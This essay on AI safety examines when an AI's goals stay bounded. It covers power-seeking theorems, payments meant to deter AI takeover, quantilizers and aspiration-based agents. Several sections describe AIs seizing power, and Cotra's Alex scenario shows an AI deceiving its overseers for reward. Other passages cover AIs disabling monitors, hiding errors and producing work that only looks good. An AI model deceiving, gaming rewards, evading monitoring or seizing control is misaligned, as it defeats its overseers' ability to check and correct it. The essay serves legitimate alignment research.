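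Forethought argues that payment usually outweighs any reason the AI might have to seize power to prevent such disasters, because even a small payment greatly reduces the loss from a disaster. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster with 2,000 red paperclips, and a successful rebellion would prevent it. If rebellion has a 50% chance of success, rebelling leaves a 10% chance of the disaster. Cooperating leaves the full 20%, but in 51% of those cases the AI has its $394 and can make 394 blue paperclips, which on this curve remove about 98% of the loss. The chance of a disaster without the payment is 9.8%, so the AI cooperates, but by a very small margin.

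The problem is worse if the AI's goal is human welfare. A risk-averse agent tries to avoid the outcomes it ranks worst, which may require drastic action. Forethought warns that a risk-averse AI with this goal might refuse a very beneficial instruction because it carried a tiny risk of a hellish future, or might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule that future out. It therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximizing welfare without constraints.

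### Teaching the curve

Developers can't write a utility function directly into a modern AI system, so training has to produce the caution. Forethought suggests offering AIs real choices between sums of money and rewarding the choices that fit the intended curve. It also proposes paying an AI during ordinary training, with each payment set to raise the utility of the AI's total wealth in proportion to its reward. When the steps are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, as they did for the fall in the drive. The final utility is then a constant plus a multiple of the return, so a policy that improves one also improves the other.

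For instance, suppose α is 0.01 and each unit of reward should add 0.1 to utility, without discounting. The first unit earns the AI $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31. The tenth would have to raise its utility from 0.9 to 1, which no finite payment can do, so the trainer has to limit the total reward or use smaller steps.

The hardest question is whether a model that is cautious about small sums would also be cautious about a chance to control the world. Forethought proposes training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, but admits that those tests would still be far from a real opportunity to take over. It reports that in initial experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical ones. Those results are encouraging about how models choose between gambles in tests, but developers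 can't safely offer a model a real chance at world domination to see whether it declines.

The training also has to target the right quantity. Forethought rejects the cheaper option of paying AIs in points, because an AI could be cautious about points and still value every paperclip equally, which would leave it with the same reason to rebel. Even caution about paperclips might not be enough. An AI whose utility is the square root of the number of paperclips is risk-averse in paperclips. But if large factories are so efficient that w dollars make w² paperclips, its utility is w, and it is risk-neutral in dollars. Conversely, an AI that values every paperclip equally is risk-averse in dollars if w dollars make only √w paperclips. Whether an AI will gamble for more resources depends on both the shape of its goal and what those resources can do for that goal.

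## The view that dependence on resources is what remains

The fourth view combines the shape of a goal and what resources can do for it in a single quantity, the attainable value V(R). This is the highest expected utility an agent can secure with resources R, such as money, energy, matter or computing power. A goal is bounded to the extent that V(R) levels off early. If V(R) stops rising at some modest amount of resources, the agent has no use for more, but if it keeps rising, the agent can always use more, including what other people already have.

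To keep the comparison simple, we assume for now that the agent can tell for certain when it has succeeded and that its achievements need no upkeep, so paperclips don't rust and a heated room never cools. The dispute over whether an agent with a finite target ever has nothing more to gain is largely about what happens without these assumptions.

### Four goals compared

Suppose one unit of resources can make one paperclip or warm a room by one degree, and the room starts at 17 degrees. The score for the first three goals in the table is minus the distance from the target, and the score for the last is the number of paperclips.

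| Goal | V with nothing | V with 3 units | V with 10 units | V with 10⁴⁵ units | V levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This room at 20°C | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 units |
| Ten paperclips | −10 | −7 | 0 | 0 | 10 units |
| 10⁵⁰ paperclips | −10⁵⁰ | −10⁵⁰ + 3 | −10⁵⁰ + 10 | −10⁵⁰ + 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁰ units |
| As many paperclips as possible | 0 | 3 | 10 | 10⁴⁵ | Never |

V(R) never falls as R grows, even for a goal that penalizes excess. An eleventh paperclip would lower the score of an agent that wants exactly ten, but extra wire would not, because the agent can leave it unused. So V(R) has the same shape for a goal that peaks at ten paperclips as for one that plateaus there.

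Below 10⁵⁰ units, the goal of making 10⁵⁰ paperclips and the goal of making as many as possible still differ only by a constant, so each extra unit adds exactly 1 to both. The whole Milky Way would provide only about 2 × 10⁴⁵ units, so classifying goals by V(R) groups the target of 10⁵⁰ with the open-ended goal, and the target of ten with the heated room. Classifying by satiability alone would put all three targets in one class.

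Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the best use of any given resources or the point where V(R) levels off, beyond which more resources don't help. If we double every score and add 100, V for the goal of ten paperclips becomes 80 with no resources, 86 with 3 units, and 100 with 10 units or more, so it still levels off at 10 units.

The steepness of the curve does change, so it can't tell us how badly one agent wants resources compared with another. A better comparison is the risk each would take to get more. Suppose an agent has R units that it hasn't used yet. It could try to seize enough to bring its total to R′, but if it fails it will lose everything. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds

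p = (V(R) − V(0)) / (V(R′) − V(0)).

Rescaling the scores doesn't change p, because added constants cancel within each bracket and multipliers cancel in the ratio. An agent that wants ten paperclips and has 3 units would try for 10⁴⁵ units only if its chance of success were above 30%. With 10 units it would never try, because the chance would have to be above 100%. The agents that want 10⁵⁰ paperclips or as many as possible would stake their 10 units on any chance better than 1 in 10⁴⁴.

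V(R) depends on the world as well as on the goal. A heater that is half as efficient would need 6 units to bring the room to 20 degrees. Goals that sound small can also require a lot of resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might turn the Earth into computers to help it. One proof is enough, so the goal is satiable, but if finding it takes a computer the size of a planet, V(R) levels off only once the machine has a planet's worth of resources.

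A deadline can also make extra power useless. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) gives the example of having to get someone coffee within five minutes. Taking over the world doesn't help with that if it would take longer than five minutes.

A critic could object that the fourth view therefore compares situations instead of goals. That is true, but people wanted bounded goals so they could predict whether an AI would try to take what others have, and nobody can predict this from the utility function alone.

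### Why most goals seem to need more

Researchers who worry about AI usually expect V(R) to keep rising well beyond whatever an AI starts with. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them, and that one of these is a drive to acquire resources. He explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that almost any goal benefits from more space, time, free energy and matter, and that an AI has no automatic reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

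*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), which grew out of *The Basic AI Drives* and the talk, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, so it has a motive to break into computers and rob banks. This is plausible if the robot wants to win as many games as possible. But if its only goal is to beat one particular beginner once, a laptop is probably enough, and stolen money wouldn't help.

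*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes more exactly when resources help. Its model divides the universe into regions. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and tries to maximize the total. At each step it distributes its resources among the regions, and the resources in a region determine what it can do there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources it uses and produces more. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

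Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in the region where humans live, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best plans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that at least one of its best plans then includes extracting resources from that region. Their second theorem has a stronger conclusion, that *every* best plan includes doing so, but it needs a further condition. The extra resources must allow a better result elsewhere than the best one the agent could achieve without them. If the agent has R without the region and the region would yield r, the condition is

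V(R + r) > V(R).

This condition fails once V(R) has levelled off. An agent that wants ten paperclips and has wire for six meets the condition, so it will take four more pieces of wire from wherever they are easy to get. If it has wire for ten, only the first theorem applies. Taking more wire is then just as good as leaving it, and any small drawback to fetching it would make leaving it better. An agent that wants 10⁵⁰ paperclips would still meet the condition after using up the whole Milky Way.

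The third theorem covers an agent that cares about the human region, but only up to some limit. Every best plan still includes extracting resources from the region if the gain elsewhere exceeds that limit. For example, suppose an agent dislikes stripping the region as much as it would dislike losing five paperclips. If it wants ten paperclips and already has wire for six, stripping the region can add at most four to its score, so it leaves the region alone however much wire is there. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will strip the region if it holds enough wire for six more.

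Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their model with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it but yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions weighted more than others. If it gives the human region no weight, and the other regions contain enough 0s, it burns all the bits in the human region or all but one. If it gives the human region some weight, it sets many of the bits there to 1 and burns the rest. They conclude that the agent doesn't leave the human region alone, whatever its values are.

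But every agent in this toy universe wants as many 1s as possible. Suppose instead that an agent wants ten 1s in its own region, which contains eight 1s and twelve 0s. It can burn two of its 0s and use the energy to flip two others. It then has the best possible outcome under its goal, and it has no use for the energy in the human region.

The same difference affects an argument about the Earth. Some people expect powerful AIs to ignore us because there is far more energy elsewhere in space. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an AI could take both. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and an AI would leave it only if taking it used up more than it yielded. This is a good reply if the AI's goal is open-ended, because the Earth's energy would still be useful to an AI that already had the asteroid belt's. It doesn't work if the asteroid belt can fully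 satisfy the goal, because the AI would then have no use for the Earth's energy.

### What the theorems leave open

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, doubts that results of this kind show much about whether AI will threaten humanity. Resources may help with many goals, but agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the rule of law. To support the fear of catastrophe, one has to show that many AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, not just that they would seek power.

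He finds the theorems about indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising, and compares such agents to himself grinding coffee beans, whose welfare he cares little about. For agents that care somewhat about humans, he points out that designers choose how much weight the human region gets and could make it large. They could also bound the agent's utility or make the agent risk-averse, so that large gains elsewhere would not justify large harms in that region.

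A ceiling on utility helps less than Thorstad suggests if the agent doesn't care about humans at all. The paperclip machine whose utility is n/(n + 1) for n paperclips has a utility of 0.99 with wire for 99. One more piece of wire still raises that slightly, so the second theorem applies and the machine takes whatever it can easily take. With the ceiling, though, a little concern for humans can be enough to protect them. No amount of extra wire can add more than 0.01, so the machine will leave the human region alone if it counts stripping it as a loss of 0.01. If V(R) has levelled off completely, the machine has no motive to take the wire even without that concern.

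Thorstad also criticizes a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They proved that most reward functions favour actions that keep more options open, such as avoiding being switched off. They count reward functions by reassigning the same rewards to different states in every possible way. Thorstad objects that human designers don't assign rewards at random. The count also depends on how many states there are to choose from. If designers replaced the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which an AI could do nothing but count sheep, then by the same theorem most reward functions would favour going there. In any case, we can't learn from a count of goals where V(R) levels off for the particular goal a designer chose.

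Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that the claim may be of limited use for prediction. V(R) helps to explain how both could be true. Most goals benefit from some additional resources, but an AI that needs a little more computing time would affect others very differently from one that needs a galaxy.

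### Satisfying an AI that wants little

Wanting more resources is not enough to make an AI try to seize them. According to Carlsmith, a rational AI compares its best plan for taking over with its best plan that doesn't involve taking over. The comparison depends on how satisfied the AI would be without a takeover, how much it would value the result of one, how likely it is to succeed, how much it would mind failing, and how much it objects to what it would have to do to take over. Developers can influence the first factor by giving the AI some of what it wants.

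*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends doing this when an AI has picked up unintended wants that take few resources to satisfy. The main candidate is the desire for a high score mentioned earlier, which developers can satisfy without changing the public model. An AI might instead want its behaviour reinforced, meaning that developers use the score to calculate an adjustment to the model. If the AI didn't mind, they could apply the adjustment to a copy and never deploy it.

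The proposal excludes some wants even though they use hardly any resources. An AI might want to disable the systems that monitor it or to hide errors in its work. Doing either takes very little energy or money, so V(R) levels off almost at once, but no developer should agree to it. The proposal also excludes wanting influence over the models that do a company's most important work, and wanting high scores only as a means to long-term power. So an AI whose V(R) levels off early has no use for everyone else's resources, but what it wants may still be harmful.

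The proposal compares wants that take little to satisfy to hunger. Hunger is compatible with being a good person, but almost anyone who had to lie or steal in order to eat would do so. A hungry dog may work harder for its trainer, but only while the trainer controls the food and can see what the dog is doing. The proposal predicts that developers will need AIs for safety research that humans can't check closely. An AI hungry for high scores could get them there by producing work that only looks good.

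Punishing the AI may make this worse. In a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, an AI called Alex sometimes deceives its developers to get more reward. Whenever they catch it, they train it not to deceive them, which teaches it to avoid getting caught. Eventually it is confident enough to seize control of its rewards permanently. The Redwood proposal would have the developers find out what Alex wants and provide it.

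### Finding the payment

To find out how much payment is enough, developers pick a task like those the AI does in practice. They choose a satiation level, such as 0.99, and a neutral outcome for an AI that gets caught misbehaving, such as no payment or an average score. They then look for a payment, S, that the AI finds about as attractive as a 99% chance of the outcome it most wants among those that are cheap to provide, and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome. They can add a bonus to S for doing the task well. The offers have to be real, and developers repeat them on different tasks to learn how S varies.

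Von Neumann and Morgenstern used this method to measure utility. If the neutral outcome has a utility of 0 and the best outcome that takes few resources has a utility of 1, then S has a utility of 0.99. For an AI that wants a score between 0 and 1 and values equal increases equally, S is a score of 0.99. If the AI's utility is the square root of the score, S is a score of about 0.98.

Once the AI is at work, it gets S after each task unless developers catch it undermining their control. Suppose it is 90% confident that they will keep paying, and that a broken promise would leave it with the neutral outcome. Cooperating is then worth

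0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891.

Suppose a successful takeover would get the AI the best outcome that needs few resources, worth 1, and a failed one would get it the neutral outcome, worth 0. An attempt is then worth its chance of success. Cooperating with payment is worth 0.891, so the AI has no reason to attempt a takeover while it puts that chance below 89.1%. Without payment, cooperating would be worth 0, and even the smallest chance of success would be reason enough to try.

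The threshold depends more on the AI's trust in its developers than on their generosity. Raising the satiation level from 0.99 to 0.999 moves the threshold only from 89.1% to 89.9%, while raising the AI's confidence in its developers from 90% to 99% moves it from 89.1% to 98%.

The threshold is this high only because a takeover would give the AI nothing better than the developers could have provided. If controlling the world were worth 100 to it instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 0.891%. Payments might still deter such an AI if it were risk-averse enough, as in Forethought's proposal, but satiation works even for a risk-neutral AI.

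### A trial with Claude

The author tried a simplified version in two separate conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic. Each time, the model received a draft of the proposal and a request to explain how the Stamp Act, a British tax on printed paper, contributed to the American Revolution. It could also choose between a guaranteed $50 donation to a charity, with $5 more for a good answer, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most.

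In the first conversation the model chose the donation, but said it didn't think it had hidden preferences of the kind the draft described. The author admits a mistake in the offer, which capped the cheap thing at $50 and so made the certain donation at least as good as the gamble. In the second conversation the cap was $60, and the model refused to choose. It answered the history question both times. The author donated the $55 to GiveDirectly, although the model's recorded choice was the Against Malaria Foundation.

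Two conversations can't establish a value for S, and a refusal to choose doesn't show which options a model is indifferent between. The denials also don't show that Claude has no such wants. A summary of its reasoning in the second conversation included "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up". The author took this as a sign that the model may have thought such wants were unwelcome. Choices on real tasks would be better evidence than what a model says about itself after reading a description of the test.

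### Drawbacks of satiation

The author thinks the biggest obstacle at present is probably finding out what an AI wants. An AI may not believe the offer, or may worry that developers will trust it less if it admits to wanting high scores. A successful deal could also lead developers to dismiss strange behaviour as a harmless quirk when it is a sign of something worse.

A satisfied AI may also do less work. A satiation level of 0.99 leaves only the last hundredth of the AI's possible utility for bonuses, which may not be enough to keep it working after its code has failed a test for the tenth time. Readers of the proposal's drafts disagreed about this more than about anything else. Some saw no reason why the AI would work less, and others thought it nearly certain. Developers could train the AI to work hard despite the payments, but that might teach it to want more than they can cheaply provide.

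The most serious risk comes from an AI that has other wants as well. If its motivation is 90% a desire for high scores and 10% a desire for power, then once it has the scores, the desire for power will drive its behavior. The author thinks such an AI would act much like one that wanted only power, except that it would be more afraid of getting caught and losing its high scores. Before satiating an AI, developers would need to be fairly sure that nearly all its unintended wants take few resources to satisfy, which is harder than finding one that does.

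The threshold also explains why satiation can't work indefinitely, even if every want takes few resources to satisfy. For an AI with 90% confidence in its developers, the threshold is 89.1%. If its chance of taking over were 95%, it would seize control to get the same small amount of resources more reliably.

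## The view that the difference lies in how the agent computes

Attainable value measures the best an agent could do with its resources, but not every agent searches for the best option. An ordinary thermostat connected to a power station and a bank account would still only turn the heating on and off. The fifth view holds that restating the goal as maximization hides this difference, because "maximize minus the distance from 20 degrees" describes what a device achieves, and two devices that fit the description can work in different ways.

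### A thermostat and a planner

A thermostat reacts to an error signal, the gap between the temperature and its setting. A planner uses a model of the house to predict the temperatures each available plan would produce. It scores those temperatures and carries out the plan with the highest total.

In the earlier example, the room starts at 17 degrees and warms by a degree an hour. If turning on the heater is the best plan available, both devices turn it on and get the same scores, so nobody watching the room could tell which device was controlling the heater.

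Suppose something blocks the heater's vent. The thermostat keeps the heater running, but the room stays at 17, for a total of −30 over ten hours. The planner searches for alternatives. Clearing the vent takes an hour, after which the room warms as before, for a total of −9. Taking a powerful portable heater from the flat next door brings the room to 20 within the first hour, for a total of −3. The planner takes the neighbour's heater because its score counts only the temperature of this room.

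This goal can be fully satisfied with few resources, so the search for the best plan causes the theft. The harm also depends on which plans the planner can consider. If its only options were "on" and "off", it could do no more than the thermostat. The thermostat can still do harm, since it may burn fuel needlessly all night.

The two devices choose differently when the vent is blocked, so they have different utility functions if the function has to fit their behaviour in every possible situation. But people usually infer a device's goal from how it behaves in ordinary conditions, and there the same function fits both devices. Knowing how a device computes helps to predict what it will do when conditions change.

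### Finding a cost for a rule

Researchers in control theory, the branch of engineering that covers thermostats and autopilots, have studied how much they can infer about a device's goal from its behaviour. A standard method, the linear-quadratic regulator, starts with a cost function and derives the feedback rule that minimises it. This rule sets the device's action according to the current error. "Linear" refers to how the system responds to the action, and "quadratic" to the squared terms in the cost function.

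For example, let x be the room's temperature minus 20, and let u be the change that a heating and cooling system makes in an hour. If the room neither gains nor loses heat by itself, the next gap is x + u. Suppose each hour costs x² + 2u², so the engineer minds both discomfort and the use of energy. Let px² be the lowest possible total cost from a gap of x onwards. The engineer has to choose u to minimize

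x² + 2u² + p(x + u)².

The best u is −px/(2 + p). Substituting this into the formula and setting the result equal to px² gives p² − p − 2 = 0, so p is 2 and u is −x/2. The system should therefore close half the gap every hour. A room at 12 degrees warms by 4 degrees, then 2, then 1, for a total cost of 128. The total would be 192 if the system closed the whole gap in the first hour, and about 165 if it closed a quarter of the gap each hour.

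The engineer does this calculation once, and the finished device only measures the gap and multiplies it by −1/2. If energy became more expensive and the cost changed to x² + 20u², a planner that recalculated would close only a fifth of the gap each hour, but the device would still close half.

The inverse problem starts with the rule and looks for a cost that would make it optimal. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, solved some simple cases. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman gave conditions under which a linear feedback rule is optimal for some quadratic cost. In the heating example, suppose the rule closes a fraction k of the gap each hour, and the cost is qx² + ru², with q and r both positive. The rule is optimal if

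r/q = (1 − k)/k².

Any k between 0 and 1 therefore has a cost that fits it. Closing half the gap corresponds to a ratio of 2, and closing nine-tenths of it to about 0.12. But if k is 1.5, the ratio would have to be negative. The room then goes from 12 degrees to 24, then 18, then 21. The gaps are the same size as when k is 0.5, but every temperature change is three times as large, so the system uses more energy for the same discomfort.

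Kalman's condition therefore rules out some devices, but a richer kind of cost removes this restriction. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, showed that every linear feedback rule without memory is optimal for some quadratic cost that includes a product of state and control, such as ux. For the system that overshoots, one such cost is

(u + 1.5x)² = u² + 3ux + 2.25x².

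The rule u = −1.5x makes this cost 0 every hour, and any other action raises it, because the formula penalizes departures from the rule. Shah's recipe for describing any agent as a maximizer worked the same way.

Even when a cost exists, the rule doesn't identify a unique one. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, note that multiplying the whole cost by a positive number leaves the best controller unchanged. Such rescaling preserves every preference, but quadratic costs that aren't multiples of each other can also lead to the same rule, according to Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020) in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*. For example, if the cost also includes the squared temperature of a garden that the heater can't affect, the best rule for the room stays the same, so nobody could learn from the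 rule whether the designer cared about the garden.

Knowing that a rule is optimal for some cost can still be useful. Palan and colleagues fitted a control rule to a few expert demonstrations and required it to satisfy Kalman's condition. In simulations with four state variables and two controls, the fitted rule sometimes had infinite cost without this requirement, but never with it. The condition concerns a rule's behaviour, not how it is computed, so a device that multiplies by −1/2 and a planner that recalculates the answer every hour both satisfy it.

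### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, distinguishes two processes that people call optimization. A selection process evaluates candidates and eventually outputs one. A program that tests millions of settings for a neural network works like this, and its failed attempts don't matter. A control process acts in the world and follows only one path, so every action matters. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly ten routes and keep the best.

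Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. By that definition, a bottle cap isn't an optimizer, even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle. Thermostats and plants aren't optimizers either, although a plant pursues complicated ends in a changing environment. Demski thinks systems become agent-like at some point before they start to search, and that a powerful controller without internal search could still be badly misaligned, though it wouldn't plan a betrayal in advance.

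Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller, because it plays one game and can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching through many. Demski calls search inside a controller the best way we know to build very powerful controllers. This complicates plans to make capable AI safe by leaving search out. Search can also happen before the device exists, as when an engineer derives a feedback rule or a training program adjusts a neural network. Demski admits to some confusion and suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

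Brains seem to combine setpoint control with more flexible learning. Millidge's *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* compares the brain's regulation of hunger to a PID controller, which responds to the size of an error, how much it has built up, and how fast it is changing. A few clusters of cells in the hypothalamus monitor signals about food and blood sugar, and make food more or less rewarding to the brain's learning system in response. The loop works like a thermostat, but it controls what a much more flexible system pursues.

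In one experiment, animals that had always disliked very salty water pursued it as soon as they were short of salt for the first time. Millidge thinks such behavior is hard to explain with standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent must usually retrain when its reward changes. Millidge suggests that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and adds them up, weighted by current needs. Suppose the left path is worth 5 in food and 1 in water, and the right path is worth 1 in food and 4 in water. An animal that gives all the weight to food goes left. If thirst shifts all the weight to water, it goes right at once, without relearning anything. A commenter thought it more likely that the animals in the experiment imagine the salt and how it would feel, which would be a form of planning.

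Either way, the goal can still be restated as maximization. Millidge notes that a utility function can describe such an animal if it includes the animal's internal state, as the drive in homeostatic reinforcement learning does. But that function would not show that a simple loop can turn the pursuit of food up or down from outside, the feature Millidge wants to copy in AI.

### Aiming at an expected total

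Some researchers try to build planners that don't maximize. SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents whose goal is an "aspiration", such as making the expected total of some quantity equal to a stated number. Suppose one action yields 4 and another yields 10. If the aspiration is 7, the agent chooses between them with equal probability. If it is 9, the agent takes the second action with probability (9 − 4)/(10 − 4), or 5/6.

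The SatisfIA agent differs from a satisficer whose goal is an expected total of *at least* 7. Such a satisficer could meet its goal by maximizing and getting an expected total of 10, which would be a failure for the SatisfIA agent.

When a task has several steps, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. As events change this range, it keeps its aspiration at the same relative position within it. In one of the project's examples, an agent can take public transport to a market, where it can buy one or two packs of three apples. It has a 2/3 chance of arriving before the market closes, so the trip can yield between 2 and 4 apples on average. Suppose the aspiration is 3, halfway between them. If the agent arrives, it can get 3 or 6 apples, and halfway is now 4.5, so it tosses a coin to decide between one pack and two. Its overall average is 2/3 of 4.5, which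 is 3.

The project proves that this method always achieves the aspiration if the agent's model of the world is correct and the aspiration lies within the initial range. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to goals that involve several quantities at once.

The guarantee covers only the average. If an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and aspires to one apple in total, the basic method can have it toss a coin each day, so it ends up with none a quarter of the time and two a quarter of the time. An agent with a true setpoint of one apple would buy one.

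The coin toss also shows that these agents differ from expected utility maximizers in their preferences as well as their method. An agent that aspires to an average of 7 prefers an even chance of 4 or 10 to getting either number for certain. No expected utility maximizer could have those preferences, because the expected utility of a gamble always lies between the utilities of its best and worst outcomes. One could describe the agent as maximizing −|E[total] − 7|, but that isn't an expected utility, because it scores the average total instead of scoring each outcome and averaging the scores. Armstrong's satisficer violates the independence axiom in the same way.

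SatisfIA therefore defines a maximizer by its algorithm, which takes an objective function, runs a procedure to find the highest-scoring action, and outputs it. Without this condition, every agent would count as a maximizer, as the project points out and Shah's recipe illustrates. SatisfIA's own agents do calculate the highest and lowest achievable totals, but only to find the range.

Avoiding maximization in this sense doesn't make an agent safe. The simplest way to hit a target average is to choose at random between the policy that maximizes the total and the one that minimizes it. An agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level might randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA's algorithm can choose less extreme actions because many policies usually achieve the same aspiration, while few maximize a given function. The hope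 is to use this freedom to choose safer policies.

The first attempts didn't work well. In one test case, an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can harvest at most six a day. A penalty for letting its aspiration approach the edge of the achievable range made it harvest the maximum on the first two days. A penalty for extreme daily harvests made it put off the work and harvest the maximum on the last two. The project attributes both results to penalties that account for only one step ahead, and is studying measures that cover more steps, such as how much disorder the agent could cause if it tried.

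The project also assumes that programmers write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the agent's knowledge of the world. That rules out a single large neural network that learns how to act, so developers couldn't apply the guarantee to such a system just by giving it a target.

### Choosing from the top tenth

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed another alternative, the quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Her abstract, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes a maximizer that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts with a set of actions, such as those a human trader might take, and their usual probabilities. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, q, in proportion to those probabilities.

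If q is 10%, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was to begin with. Suppose that one in a million of the trader's possible actions would crash the market, and that these are the most profitable. A maximizer would always choose one of them, but the quantilizer would do so only once in 100,000 decisions. Over a thousand independent decisions, the chance of a crash would rise to about 1%. Lowering q makes the agent more effective and more like a maximizer, while setting it to 100% makes the agent imitate the trader.

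The protection depends on the starting probabilities. If the trader often did something disastrous, the quantilizer could do it even more often. The protection works for a utility function of any shape, because it limits how strongly the agent selects among its options. A reckless maximizer and a fairly cautious quantilizer can therefore have the same utility function, as the fifth view implies.

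### Would a lazy AI stay lazy?

*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such restraint probably wouldn't last in a very capable AI. Its example is someone who hates doing any more work than necessary and sees a chance to create a servant that will do all of it. Someone who doesn't mind work, but stops once the job is done, might also find building the servant as easy as doing the job. *Can we just make it lazy?*, a shorter answer in the same supplement, adds that a lazy AI wouldn't mind curing itself of laziness if that took little effort. Armstrong made the same point about satisficers.

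The argument is strongest when the work never ends, and most setpoint goals need continual upkeep. Suppose keeping a room at 20 degrees takes an agent 5 units of effort a day, and building a servant to do it takes 20 units once. A lazy agent, which minimizes its own effort, will heat the room itself for a single day but build the servant if it expects to need heating for more than four days. Such an agent is itself a maximizer, because its score is minus its own effort, and the servant's effort doesn't count.

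The argument is weaker for an agent that merely stops when the job is done. If building a servant to do the job is as easy as doing it, the agent is indifferent between the two, like a satisficer that already has enough. A quantilizer that imitates people would rarely build a servant if people rarely do. Even that may be too often, because a single servant that maximizes without limit could do all the damage its maker was designed to avoid.

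The supplement also predicts that training won't produce deep laziness. Even if a large international effort penalized an AI for trying too hard, the result, according to the supplement, would be "something like a surface patch" that would fail once developers had pushed the AI until it could cure cancer. The main reason it gives is that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing a little, but not too much, and never building anything that pushes harder.

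It presents this as a recurring lesson of past research, but offers no experiment or proof, and says the underlying reason is hard to convey. The brain is some evidence against it, because evolution produced a simple way to make animals stop eating. Millidge points out that insects have hunger loops too, and infers that the algorithms behind them are probably very simple. But animals can't redesign their own brains, and Millidge doubts that these loops would survive if they could. He thinks many people would remove the loops that make pleasure fade. So these examples can't show what an AI would do if it could rewrite itself.

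SatisfIA acknowledges the same gap in its own work. An agent that doesn't maximize might still get others to maximize, and the project says a rule against this is beyond its present scope. Such a rule would be hard to write, because the agent would have to recognize any kind of maximizer, including a company it hired or a program it trained.

If an agent can build or become a maximizer, knowing how it computes today lets us predict only its current choices, because a different process may make the later ones. A thermostat remains a thermostat because its only options are on and off. A planner that can write software will avoid building maximizers only if its goal, or some limit on its options, gives it a reason to. A score that peaks at 20 degrees gives it a reason not to build a program that would overheat the room, but no reason not to build one that searches endlessly for ways to keep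 the room at exactly 20.

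## Whether a finite target leaves an agent with nothing more to gain

An agent that wanted ten paperclips had no use for an eleventh piece of wire, but only because we assumed that it could be certain of having ten and that paperclips never rust. Without those assumptions, even an agent with a modest target might always have some use for more. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give three reasons to expect this in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI may never be certain that it has achieved a goal, it may want to protect something until the end of time, or it may have many wants, at least one of which has no limit. They conclude that in each case the AI would prefer to use the rest of the universe's resources for that one unfinished aim.

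Yudkowsky and Soares don't put numbers on these arguments. The numbers below are only illustrations of how much an agent would risk to get more resources under each argument.

### Doubt

The best-known version of the argument from doubt is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that a reasonable AI that has made its target of a million paperclips never considers it completely impossible that it has failed, so it expects more utility from recounting them than from halting. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the same chapter, applies the argument to a target of ten.

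Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, gives the example of the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron in *Fantasia*. Even if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to become surer, in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. Soares thinks that maximizing the *expected* score makes the broom's goal open-ended, although the goal looks bounded because the broom gets no extra points for extra water.

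Whether doubt leads an agent to exceed its target depends on whether a surplus lowers its score. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that it has ten paperclips, and otherwise it has nine. If ten or more counts as success, making another raises its chance of success to 100%. But if its score is minus the distance from ten, making another lowers its expected score from −0.001 to −0.999. An agent with a true setpoint therefore wouldn't make spares, though it might still use a lot of resources on counting.

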